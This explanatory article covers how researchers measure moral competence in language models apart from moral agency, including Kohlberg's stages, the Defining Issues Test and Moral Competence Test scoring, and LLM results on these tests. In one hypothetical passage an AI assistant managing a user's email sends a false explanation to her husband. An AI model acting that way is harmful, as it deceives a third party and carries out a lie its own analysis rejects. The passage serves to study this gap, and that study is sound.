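# Measuring moral competence in AI separately from claims of moral agency

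## What is moral competence, and how does it differ from moral agency?

Moral competence, in research on artificial intelligence, is the ability of a system to produce morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations in a case. Moral agency, by contrast, is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer moral questions for many people, and psychologists, philosophers and AI companies are trying to measure how well they do it. Much of that work began with tests psychologists had built for humans. People have long disagreed about whether a program could ever be a moral agent, and measuring competence is appealing partly because it might not require settling that dispute.

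Suppose two women ask the same chatbot for a cover story to tell their husbands. One is planning a surprise party for hers and needs to explain where she will be on Saturday. The other has run up £9,000 in credit-card debt, and her husband has asked why the statements stopped coming. The chatbot gives the first woman an alibi about helping a friend build a wardrobe. Instead of a lie, it gives the second advice on how to tell her husband about the debt. Most people would think both replies were about right.

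That judgement concerns moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever process. A crude filter that blocks every request containing both "husband" and "debt" would have led to the same pair of replies. Moral competence also requires that the replies differ because of what makes the two lies different. The first husband will learn the truth on Saturday and be glad of it, while the debt is also the second husband's problem, and the lie keeps him from dealing with it. Facts like these, which count as reasons for or against an action, are the morally relevant features of a case. The UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, observes in an article on this research that a surprise party can excuse a lie to one's spouse. The day of the week is not morally relevant, since deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

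Suppose the chatbot had written the second lie, and six months later the couple lost their flat. People might blame the wife, or the company that sells the chatbot. Whether the chatbot itself could deserve any of the blame is a question about moral agency. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, an entry in a teaching glossary, defines a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and can answer for his or her actions, and adds that children may have little or no such capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The chatbot's reply would have helped to cause the loss, but philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot could meet the other two conditions. *Asymmetric Communication*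 (2026) describes two camps. Some philosophers think a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be enough for agency, while sceptics hold that present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

Moral status concerns how others should treat the chatbot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. If the second woman typed abuse at the chatbot for an hour, its moral status would determine whether she had wronged it. Status does not depend on agency. A dog's suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, though nobody holds a dog responsible for what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates competence, agency and status in the same way, because people who talk to a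 fluent program tend to confuse them.

### Where the definitions disagree

The contrast between moral performance and moral competence comes from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the UAB Reporter, which interviewed co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, moral performance is whether a system can produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is whether it can base those outputs on morally relevant considerations.

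Freire and colleagues trace the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used competence to mean a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance to mean the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Linguists mostly had in mind cases where performance understates competence, as when a fluent speaker stumbles when tired. Haas and colleagues are more worried about appropriate answers that don't come from the relevant competence. Both can happen, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single success or failure is not enough to show whether a system has a capacity.

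A year earlier, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) had defined moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". Taken literally, this condition is weaker than the one in the *Nature* paper in one respect, because the keyword filter also acts in accordance with a principle, without responding to anything that makes the principle apply. It is stronger in another, because it requires the ability to act, and a chatbot that only gives advice has not yet acted on any of it. The tests in the paper do not quite match this definition. Kilov and colleagues had models pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach an overall judgement and say what further information would help. They did not consider agreement with human verdicts sufficient, because a system that perfectly predicted how people answer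 mathematical questions would also reproduce their common mistakes, and nobody would call it competent at mathematics. Their tests are therefore close in spirit to the definition by Haas and colleagues, though they assess written analysis rather than conduct.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on that study, has since drawn a distinction that accounts for the mismatch. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part of it that deals with moral reasons. He divides it into analytical competence, which is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence, which is the disposition to act on them.

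Analytical and practical competence can each occur without the other. Imagine that the woman with the debt has an AI assistant with access to her email. When asked about her situation in the abstract, the assistant explains very well why the lie would wrong her husband. The next day, while managing her correspondence, it sends him the false explanation about the statements. The assistant has good analytical competence but poor practical competence. Lazar also describes the opposite case, someone who is terrible at understanding reasons but intuitively does the right thing. It is less clear what Haas and colleagues should conclude about such a person. Their definition seems to count the person as competent if those intuitions respond to the relevant features of each case, even if the person could not name any of those features.

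These differences affect whether current AI systems count as morally competent. May told the UAB Reporter that he does not believe they do. Lazar is increasingly confident that they do, at least in analytical form and for individual cases. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from using the term differently. Lazar is referring to the ability to recognise and understand the reasons in a case that someone has written down. May doubts whether outputs depend on those reasons, and he thinks nobody has yet built adequate tests for that.

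Other researchers define the term differently. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, applied it to robots that look after or work alongside people, and included a system of norms, the language to discuss them, and moral thought and feeling. Psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages, use it to mean something closer to consistent deliberation based on those stages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses this definition. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, judge competence by behaviour alone. They expect verdicts to stay the same when only the wording changes and to shift in an orderly way when the stakes rise. The MINT Lab's research overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, finds that benchmarks also define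 competence in different ways and therefore lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

Researchers who want to measure moral competence without first settling the question of agency can define a system as morally competent if it produces morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations in the case. This definition leaves open whether the system also acts for reasons in the full sense and could deserve praise or blame. Not everyone accepts this separation. Freire and colleagues point out that current language models do not qualify as morally competent if one reserves the term for beings capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

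### Why people want the measure now

People already rely on these systems for moral judgement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as fields where language models serve as decision aids, and decisions in all of them routinely trade one moral value against another. Kilov and colleagues note that some philosophers have proposed artificial moral advisers for people who face a dilemma and have little time. The public may be receptive. According to May, recent studies found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. He objects that some researchers speak of "moral expertise" on the basis of such results, though they have no test for it.

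Language models also act as agents, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system to carry out a task over many steps. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say that evaluation has become critical because models serve as both advisers and agents. In a fuller argument about agents, Lazar says that as they grow more capable, they meet far more kinds of situation than a list of rules could cover, and that any instructions will need interpretation. Having a human review every step would cancel the benefit of using an agent, so either the agent or another program that monitors it has to recognise which reasons apply.

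Haas and colleagues argue that good performance is not enough because competence is likely to be the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. A hospital that wanted a model's help in allocating organs for transplant, an example from the UAB Reporter, could check a few hundred of the model's recommendations but not the ones it has yet to make. If the good recommendations were based on the medically and morally relevant facts about each patient, there is some reason to expect more of them, but if they were based on a resemblance to cases in the training data, the model might make a very bad recommendation for an unusual patient.

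### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts each next token, and the developers adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token slightly more probable. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly. Wasson and colleagues stress that nothing in this training objective requires a model to weigh the values at stake in a moral question. The objective doesn't rule that out either. Lazar thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from next-token prediction, much as they pick up other knowledge.

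The developers then tune the base model into an assistant. They train it first on examples of good answers and then on preferences. In the second step, people, or another model working from written principles, compare two answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Libert and colleagues describe refusing dangerous requests and complying with policy as primary objectives of this stage. Much of a chatbot's moral manner comes from this tuning. Because the judges see only the answers, preference tuning rewards moral performance directly, and moral competence only to the extent that it leads to answers the judges like. It is an open question how much the tuning teaches a model something new about morality and how much it draws out what the base model had already learned.

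A finished model's answer depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives: the user's question, any earlier conversation, and usually some instructions from the company that runs the service. It also depends on sampling, the step in which the software picks each token from the probabilities. The main setting is the temperature. If the network gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Suppose the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores one point higher. The model then answers "yes" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. When the temperature is close to zero, it practically always answers "yes".

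A model can give opposite answers to the same moral question on two occasions, even when its weights and the wording stay the same. In simulated dilemmas for AI agents, Libert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature alone could shift the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. Many recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that this can change the conclusion. Researchers call the combination of prompt, answer format, reasoning mode and sampling "elicitation". A score on a moral test always describes a model under a particular elicitation.

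### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge any test by two standards, and both apply to tests of language models. One is reliability, which means that a test gives about the same result when repeated under conditions that should make no difference. Moral tests of language models often fall short of this standard. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports an experiment with dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, in which very slight changes to the labels in the prompt could alter the conclusions about a model's moral preferences.

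A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists use the term construct validity when nobody can directly observe the property being measured, such as intelligence or moral competence. A test can be perfectly reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, and still be invalid. Suppose a test consists of requests for help with lies, and every acceptable lie happens to involve a party while every unacceptable one involves money. A model that responded only to the word "party" would get full marks every time. Outside the test, it would help a man hide his gambling losses from his wife if he mentioned that he lost the money at a party. The test would therefore also lack predictive validity, which is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour outside the test.

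## How do the human tests of moral development work?

The tests of moral development that researchers now give to language models go back to Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer, and a local inventor has a drug that might save her. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug after every other way of getting it had failed. He was more interested in people's reasons than in whether they said yes or no, and he sorted those reasons into six stages.

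Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) summarise the stages of moral development in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. At the two preconventional stages, people think about what will happen to them. At the two conventional stages, they think about what others expect and what the law requires. At the two post-conventional stages, Stages 5 and 6, they appeal to social contract, rights and universal principles, which gives them grounds to criticise the law itself. The researchers then tested language models, the best of which scored like a typical graduate student.

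| Stage | Main concern | Heinz should steal the drug because... | Heinz should not steal it because... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | his wife's family will make him pay if she dies | he will go to prison |
| 2 | Own needs and fair exchange | she would do the same for him | a prison term would cost him more than he gains |
| 3 | Approval and relationships | a good husband would | his children would be ashamed of him |
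| 4 | Law and social order | he took on a duty to her when he married | nobody is safe if desperate people ignore the law |
| 5 | Social contract and rights | people drawing up fair laws would put life above property | the inventor relied on rules that everyone had agreed to |
| 6 | Universal principles | anyone should save a life at the cost of property, even a stranger's life | other patients may need the drug, and their lives matter equally |

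Each stage includes reasons for and against stealing the drug, so a person's verdict does not reveal their stage. Two people who both think Heinz should steal it can be five stages apart. A psychologist can therefore score an answer without deciding whether the theft would be right. The scheme is still not morally neutral, because Kohlberg believed that higher stages are better and that he needed to give a philosophical argument for this.

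He also made two claims about how people develop, which *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) calls his postulates. The first is that everyone goes through the stages in the same order, though many people stop before the end. The second is that a person's moral thinking forms a structured whole, so someone who reasons at Stage 4 about Heinz should also reason at Stage 4 about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has led an exemplary life since. If both claims are true, a single number can describe how far a person has developed.

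### The Moral Judgment Interview

In Kohlberg's own test, an interviewer presents several dilemmas in which every option violates some moral principle, and the respondent says what the character should do and why. The interviewer then presses for further reasons. In the early version, the interviewer also raised counterarguments and asked what could justify the opposite decision. A trained scorer uses a transcript to assign the answers to stages of moral development.

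At first the scorer read the complete answers and chose the stage that fitted them best. According to Lind, Kohlberg's group later split the answers into separate items and had scorers match each one to a stage. They also told scorers to give an idea the higher stage if it was part of a higher-stage argument. For example, the remark that Heinz would go to prison is Stage 1 on its own, but it would be scored at a much higher stage if it were part of an argument that people who break an unjust law should accept the penalty openly.

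Kohlberg considered the scoring valid only if the results agreed with his two postulates. The early data did not agree well enough, so he and his students revised the scoring several times to improve the fit. Interview results are therefore weaker evidence for the postulates than they may seem. Lind, who developed a rival test, also objects that the revised interview dropped the counterarguments. In his view, the counterarguments made the interview a test of ability, because dealing with them was the difficult part.

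James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, doubted that people can explain their moral thinking. In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of the psychologist Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. A third team's interviewees said they did not deliberate about their moral actions. Perhaps people repeat what they think psychologists are saying, and each psychologist then quotes the people who agree. Rest and his colleagues compare moral thinking to grammar. A three-year-old follows grammatical rules without being able to state them, and an adult might recognise a good argument about rights without being able to produce it in an interview.

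### The Defining Issues Test

Rest's alternative, first published in 1974, was a multiple-choice test. The original Defining Issues Test (DIT) has six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and the 1999 revision, DIT-2, has five. In one of the new dilemmas, a father in northern India whose family is close to starving considers stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it until the price rises.

The respondent first says whether the father should take the food, then rates the importance of twelve considerations, phrased as short questions, on a five-point scale. One is whether it is only natural for a loving father to steal, which appeals to personal interest, the test's name for Stages 2 and 3. Another is whether people should uphold the community's laws, a Stage 4 concern. A post-conventional consideration is what values will be the basis for social cooperation. Finally, the respondent ranks the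 four most important considerations.

Rest and colleagues kept the questions short and cryptic so that respondents have to supply the rest of the argument. Someone who has never thought about the basis of social cooperation will probably find a question about it strange and move on to one about fathers or laws.

The oldest result of the test is the P score, the weight a respondent gives to post-conventional considerations. It depends only on how the respondent ranks the items. A post-conventional item earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth. The points for each dilemma are added and multiplied by 10, so if only the items ranked first and third are post-conventional, the dilemma scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The P score for the whole test is the average over the dilemmas. The highest possible P score on the original DIT is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than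 four post-conventional items.

The P score ignores the ratings and everything the respondent thought about the lower stages. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, introduced the N2 score to make use of this information:

$$N2 = P + 3 \times \frac{\bar r_{5,6} - \bar r_{2,3}}{s}$$

Here $\bar r_{5,6}$ is the respondent's average rating for Stage 5 and 6 items, $\bar r_{2,3}$ is the average for Stage 2 and 3 items, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the respondent's ratings of all these items. Higher ratings mean greater importance. The factor of 3 gives the two parts about equal influence, because the rating part varies about a third as much as the P score. A final rescaling gives N2 the same mean and spread as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

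Two people can have the same P score but differ on the second half of the formula. Suppose one gives post-conventional items an average rating of 4 and personal-interest items an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so the fraction is 1.6. The other rates both kinds at 4, so the fraction is zero. Both give weight to arguments about rights, but only the first has stopped giving much weight to arguments from self-interest, so the fraction raises only that person's score.

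Rest and colleagues found that N2 generally gave stronger results than P. In four studies of ethics teaching, for instance, N2 showed a clearer change between the start and end of the course. The researchers had tried dozens of other formulas on much the same studies, however, and one of these studies had suggested N2 to them. A formula chosen this way tends to look somewhat better than it is. The 1999 study of DIT-2 was a fairer trial because it used 200 new participants. In that study, N2 scores on the new test correlated more strongly with education (0.69) than P scores on the old test did (0.62).

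#### Catching people who like long words

A respondent could get a high P score by choosing whatever sounds most impressive. To detect this, the DIT includes a few meaningless "M" items in lofty language, such as this one about the starving family: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" M items have no stage and earn no points. The scorer adds up the rank weights of the M items a respondent has chosen, and on DIT-2 a total above 10 invalidates the test. Someone who ranks an M item first in two dilemmas and second in a third has a total of 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 and is excluded from the sample.

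Other checks flag missing answers, identical ratings throughout, and rankings that contradict the ratings. Rest and colleagues set the limits by trial and error, using fake answer sheets filled in at random or in the shape of a Christmas tree. The older checks had been too strict. They removed 46 of the 200 participants in the 1999 study, including 58% of the 14- and 15-year-olds, while the new ones removed eight. Discarding so many of the lowest scorers had also made the differences between age groups harder to see.

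#### Norms and evidence of validity

In that study, the average N2 score was 20.5 for ninth-graders, 30.6 for new college students, 40.4 for students finishing college and 53.3 for those in graduate or professional school. The last group had 53 people, 37 of them dental students, so it is a narrow basis for statements about graduates in general. In *Moral reasoning development*, Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues used a far larger set of 73,740 tests from 2011 to 2020 to calculate norms by education and gender.

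The main evidence that the DIT measures development is that scores rise steadily with education. In mixed samples, education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores, according to Rest and colleagues. Studies that followed students through college found average gains of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological test. Courses built around discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, against 0.09 in comparison groups. Scores also correlate above 0.6 with a separate test of how well people understand moral arguments, and they have some relation to behaviour. The test is reasonably reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.81 for DIT-2, where 1 would mean all the dilemmas ranked people identically.

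These findings fit Rest's theory, but several would also fit a test of something else that people acquire at university. One result is useful whichever explanation is right. Rest's team had used the old dilemmas for more than 25 years and wrote the new ones quickly. The two versions worked about equally well when scored in the same way, so the team concluded that there was nothing special about the Heinz dilemma.

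By then Rest and colleagues had also given up Kohlberg's idea that each stage is a "structured whole", meaning that a person reasons at the same stage across dilemmas. The DIT does not place anyone in a stage. Rest and colleagues think that people use several kinds of reasoning at once, depending on the dilemma and on what others are saying about it. They call their approach neo-Kohlbergian because it keeps Kohlberg's direction of development, with people coming to use the higher kinds of reasoning more and the lower kinds less.

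### The Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz, thought that the DIT lacked any moral task. It asks respondents which considerations they prefer, but doesn't test whether they can stick to those preferences when it is hard. Lind's *Moral competence and the democratic way of living* describes the relevant abilities as judging and acting by one's own moral principles, and settling conflicts by discussion instead of violence or power. His Moral Competence Test (MCT), formerly the Moral Judgment Test, therefore has people judge arguments that oppose their own opinion.

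*Moral judgment competence of midwifery students and its influencing factors* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's two dilemmas. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find evidence for an allegation. In the other, a doctor helps a terminally ill woman to die at her request. For each dilemma, the respondent first says whether the action was right, then rates six arguments in favour of it and six against, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). The six arguments on each side represent Kohlberg's six stages, so the whole test has 24 ratings, four for each stage.

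Somebody who approves of what the doctor did will naturally find it easier to like the arguments in his favour. The MCT measures how far the quality of the arguments, as represented by their stage, influences the ratings in spite of this. The result is the C-index, or C-score:

$$C = 100 \times \frac{SS_{\text{stage}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the average of all 24 ratings. The stage sum of squares is calculated the same way, but with each rating replaced by the average for its stage. C is the stage sum as a percentage of the total sum, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that the stages explain.

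Suppose Anna rates every argument in both dilemmas by its stage, regardless of her own opinion: −2 for Stage 1, −1 for Stage 2, 0 for Stages 3 and 4, +1 for Stage 5 and +2 for Stage 6. Each rating then equals the average for its stage, so the two sums are equal and her C-score is 100.

Ben gives every argument on his own side +2 and every argument on the other side −2. At each stage he has two ratings of +2 and two of −2, which average zero. The stage sum of squares is therefore zero, and so is his C-score.

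Most people are somewhere in between. Clara shares Anna's preference for higher stages and Ben's loyalty to his own side, and her ratings are the sum of theirs. She gives a Stage 6 argument +4 if it supports her side and 0 if it doesn't, and a Stage 1 argument 0 if it supports her side and −4 if it doesn't. Her stage averages are the same as Anna's, and their squares (4, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4) add up to 10. With four ratings per stage, the stage sum of squares is 40. Her loyalty adds 2² = 4 for each of the 24 ratings, or 96. The total is 136, so her C-score is 100 × 40/136 = 29.4.

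The formula squares the differences, so the score does not depend on their direction. If Anna reversed her ratings and consistently preferred arguments about punishment to arguments about rights, she would still score 100. Someone who filled in the test at random would not score zero, because the stage averages would differ a little by chance. With six stages and 24 ratings, the expected score for random answers is 100 × 5/23, or about 22.

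#### What the MCT measures and the DIT does not

The DIT measures which considerations people prefer, and the MCT measures whether they apply the same standard to both sides, so the results can easily differ. A man who thinks that keeping the law matters most, and rates every argument accordingly, could have a P score near zero and a C-score near 100. A student activist might rank rights and fair procedures at the top of every DIT dilemma but dismiss any appeal to them from her opponents, which would give her a high P score and a low C-score.

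*Principle-based structured case discussions* (Friedrich, Hemmerling et al., 2017) mentions a real case of such a difference. Medical students tend to prefer Stage 5 and 6 arguments by the time they enter university, yet their C-scores leave plenty of room for improvement. The paper also reports that people cannot fake a higher C-score. The likely reason is that they would have to work out which arguments share a stage and then rate them alike, without being told to.

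The two tests have partly shared origins. In the 1970s Lind noticed that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage arguments grows with education. Rest and colleagues credit him with the idea behind the second half of N2, but his own C formula did not improve on the P score when they applied it to DIT data.

#### Norms, labels and validity

Average C-scores vary a good deal between groups, and so do the labels researchers give them. Zielina, Pinkasová and colleagues tested 717 Czech students in *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* (2025), and Ludwiczak and Bronikowska tested 468 Polish 15-year-olds in *Impact of goal orientation on moral competence development in youth* (2024). The table compares their results and labels with those from Munich and from Hu and colleagues' Chinese midwifery students.

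| Study | Respondents | Mean C-score | Label for 12 | Label for 25 | Label for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | Medical students, Munich | 29.1 | low | medium | very high |
| Zielina and colleagues | Medical and psychology students, Czech Republic | 25.7 | low | sufficient | high to very high |
| Ludwiczak and Bronikowska | Vocational school pupils, Poland | 14.5 to 17.1 in four groups | low | medium | very high |
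| Hu and colleagues | Midwifery students, China | 11.8 | medium | medium | high |

The Chinese students' average of 11.8 counts as medium in their own study but would be low in the other three, so a description such as "medium moral competence" means little without the number. Zielina and colleagues cite Lind's view that people need a score above 20 to function in a free society without external control, but random answers would give 22 on average. The midwifery students scored well below that, which doesn't mean they answered thoughtlessly. They had opinions about euthanasia and break-ins, and opinions add variation that has nothing to do with stage. A score in the low twenties is the hardest to interpret, because it could come from someone like Clara with slightly stronger loyalties or from someone who answered without reading the questions.

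Ludwiczak and Bronikowska list four conditions that a version of the MCT must meet. People should on average prefer higher-stage arguments, which deals with the problem of Anna's upside-down ratings, at least for groups. Ratings of neighbouring stages should correlate more strongly than those of distant ones. People with higher C-scores should have a stronger preference for the higher stages, and C-scores should rise with education. The Polish version met all four. The first two are good evidence that Kohlberg's ordering of arguments corresponds to something in people's minds, but they are less informative about whether the C-score measures an ability.

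Evidence that education raises moral competence is mixed. Friedrich and colleagues cite several studies in which moral competence fell during medical school. Among the Czech students, first-years in medicine and psychology had nearly the same scores, but fifth-year psychology students scored about 0.56 standard deviations higher than fifth-year medical students. Zielina and colleagues interpret this as confirming a decline in medicine, although they compared different people in each year rather than following the same people over time. Defenders of the test can argue that the results reveal a problem with medical training. Critics can argue that the results count against the test, because scores are supposed to rise with education and did not do so among some of the most educated people in the country.

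Teaching can change the score, though not reliably. In Poland, a year of physical education lessons with moral dilemmas built into the games raised pupils' C-scores, while ordinary lessons did not. After a Munich ethics course based on structured discussion of medical cases, scores rose by an average of 3.2 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### Criticism from other psychologists

Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg's theory has a male bias. Kohlberg built it on interviews with boys, and it places concern for relationships at Stage 3, below law and rights. Women who think about a dilemma in terms of care would look less mature than men who think about it in terms of justice. The later tests do not show this gap. Rest and colleagues found no significant gender difference on any DIT score in their 1999 sample, and neither the Munich nor the Czech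 study found one on the MCT.

Equal scores answer only half of the objection, since care could still deserve a higher place than the theory gives it. The neo-Kohlbergians concede much of this point by distinguishing macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation between strangers, from micromorality, which concerns people's dealings with family, friends and colleagues. Impartiality is a virtue in the first and loyalty in the second, and they think Kohlberg's theory is mainly about the first. Whether to lie to one's husband about a surprise party or a credit-card debt is a micromoral question, so by their account a high DIT score gives little reason to trust someone's advice about it.

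Tanmay and colleagues note that critics have also accused the theory of favouring the individualistic cultures of richer countries. Kohlberg's interviews found very little post-conventional reasoning anywhere, which is a problem for a theory that treats it as the natural end of development. Rest and colleagues blame the interview, because it misses what people understand but cannot put into words. They also stopped defining the highest development by one philosopher's views, as Kohlberg had done with Rawls. But nearly all the participants in their 1999 study were US citizens, and 90% were Christians. Researchers have used the DIT in more than 40 countries, but this doesn't show that post-conventional thinking is more mature everywhere rather than more liberal.

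Nicholas Emler and two colleagues made the political version of this argument in 1983, when they held that differences in adults' DIT scores reflect left-right political differences, which Rest had mistaken for differences in development. The history of the test gives their argument some support. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, specialists in political science and philosophy had the highest P scores in early studies, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the scale. These specialists also tended to agree about what the characters in the dilemmas should do.

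To answer Emler, Rest and colleagues tried to predict people's views on issues such as free speech, abortion and the rights of suspects. They used N2 scores, religious fundamentalism and a five-point question asking people to place themselves between liberal and conservative. All three helped, and N2 helped the most. The DIT must therefore contain information that a person's political label does not. But a single question is a crude measure of politics, and N2 may have picked up political differences that the question missed. Support for civil liberties is also an odd outcome to predict if the worry is that the test rewards liberals.

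The psychologists Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow suggested in 1995 that the DIT is simply another test of verbal ability. Rest and colleagues reply that DIT scores still correlate with moral comprehension and political attitudes after adjusting for verbal ability. In one study, the adjusted correlation with moral comprehension was 0.51. The DIT evidently measures something besides verbal ability, at least in people.

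Jonathan Haidt's objection applies to the whole tradition. He argues that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, so studying their reasons shows how they defend their verdicts. The neo-Kohlbergians agree that people have little access to their own thinking, and they see it as an advantage that the DIT doesn't ask for explanations. They assume the considerations people recognise as important are the ones that guide their decisions outside the test. But respondents say what the character should do before they rate the considerations, and they might prefer the ones that suit their answer.

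The MCT is better suited to detecting this. Lind describes a low C-score as a sign of rationalisation, in which a person uses arguments only to support a decision, and a high score as a sign that the person uses arguments to examine the decision. Average scores below 30 mean that more than 70% of the variation comes from something other than the stage of the arguments, which is roughly what Haidt would expect. He would have more trouble explaining someone like Anna, unless her sense of which arguments are good is itself an intuition.

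## How do language models score on these tests?

Most tested language models do well on the Defining Issues Test. Results are weaker on the Moral Competence Test, which requires a respondent to judge both sides of a dispute by the same standard. When models explain their decisions in their own words, they nearly always sound post-conventional, but researchers disagree about how much weight to give this.

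### Early results on the Defining Issues Test

In the study that compared GPT-4 with graduate students, Tanmay and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's Llama2-Chat. They used five of the six original dilemmas, leaving out the one about giving a suffering patient an overdose because most of the models did not answer it. They also wrote four new dilemmas, including one in which a software engineer must choose between fixing an urgent privacy bug and going to the wedding he has promised to conduct.

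Language models sometimes favour an option just because of its place in a list. The team therefore prepared 48 prompts for each dilemma, combining eight orders of the twelve considerations with all six orders of the three possible verdicts. They set the temperature to zero so that differences among a model's answers would come mainly from the order.

GPT-4's average P score was 55.7 and GPT-3's was 29.8. In surveys of people, senior high-school pupils score about 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. Random answers would average 30.6, because three or four of the twelve considerations in each dilemma are post-conventional, so GPT-3's score does not show that it reasoned like a teenager. GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions, and when the researchers shortened them, it often ranked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, regardless of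 their stage. Children in junior high school score about 20, which is below chance, because they understand the items and prefer the less advanced ones. A score near 30 can therefore come from a fairly immature moral outlook or from not understanding the question.

The other five models scored roughly like college students. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports a similar result for ChatGPT on a simplified version of the DIT. The score on this version is the percentage of 24 questions on which the respondent picks the post-conventional option.

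The scores behind these averages varied widely between dilemmas. GPT-4 scored 87 on whether a headmaster should stop a controversial student newspaper, but only 31 on whether to report the escaped prisoner, close to the chance score of 25. It also did little better than chance on a dilemma about hiring a member of a minority in a prejudiced community. All the models answered that the man should get the job, but the considerations they ranked highest were mostly about personal interests. A benchmark that checked only verdicts would not have detected this. The human norms are also only roughly comparable, because they come from the original test and not from the four new dilemmas.

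#### The same test in six languages

A follow-up paper, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), tested three of the models on the same nine dilemmas in five more languages. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers checked them. The table gives the average P scores.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
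|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | not tested |

ChatGPT's score in Hindi is slightly too low because the average counts its missing result for the prisoner dilemma as a zero. Without that dilemma, its score would be 28.8, still a little below chance.

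Poor language skills would explain much of the table. A model that is weak in a language will choose among the considerations more or less at random, which moves its score towards 30. Hindi and Swahili make up a much smaller part of the training data than English does, and Llama2-Chat sometimes answered Swahili prompts in English. But GPT-4's score on the Heinz dilemma fell from 64 in English to 34 in Chinese, a language it handles well. Its score on a dilemma about authorship of a scientific paper was slightly higher in Hindi than in English. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the values of the societies where a language is spoken. They translated the prompts into each language and the models' answers back into English, so their data can't separate this influence from the effects of translation.

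If these scores reflected a stable level of moral development, they should depend less on the language of the test. A bilingual person might also answer somewhat differently in each language, but psychologists would be unlikely to conclude that she reasons about morality at the level of a graduate student in one and an average adult in the other.

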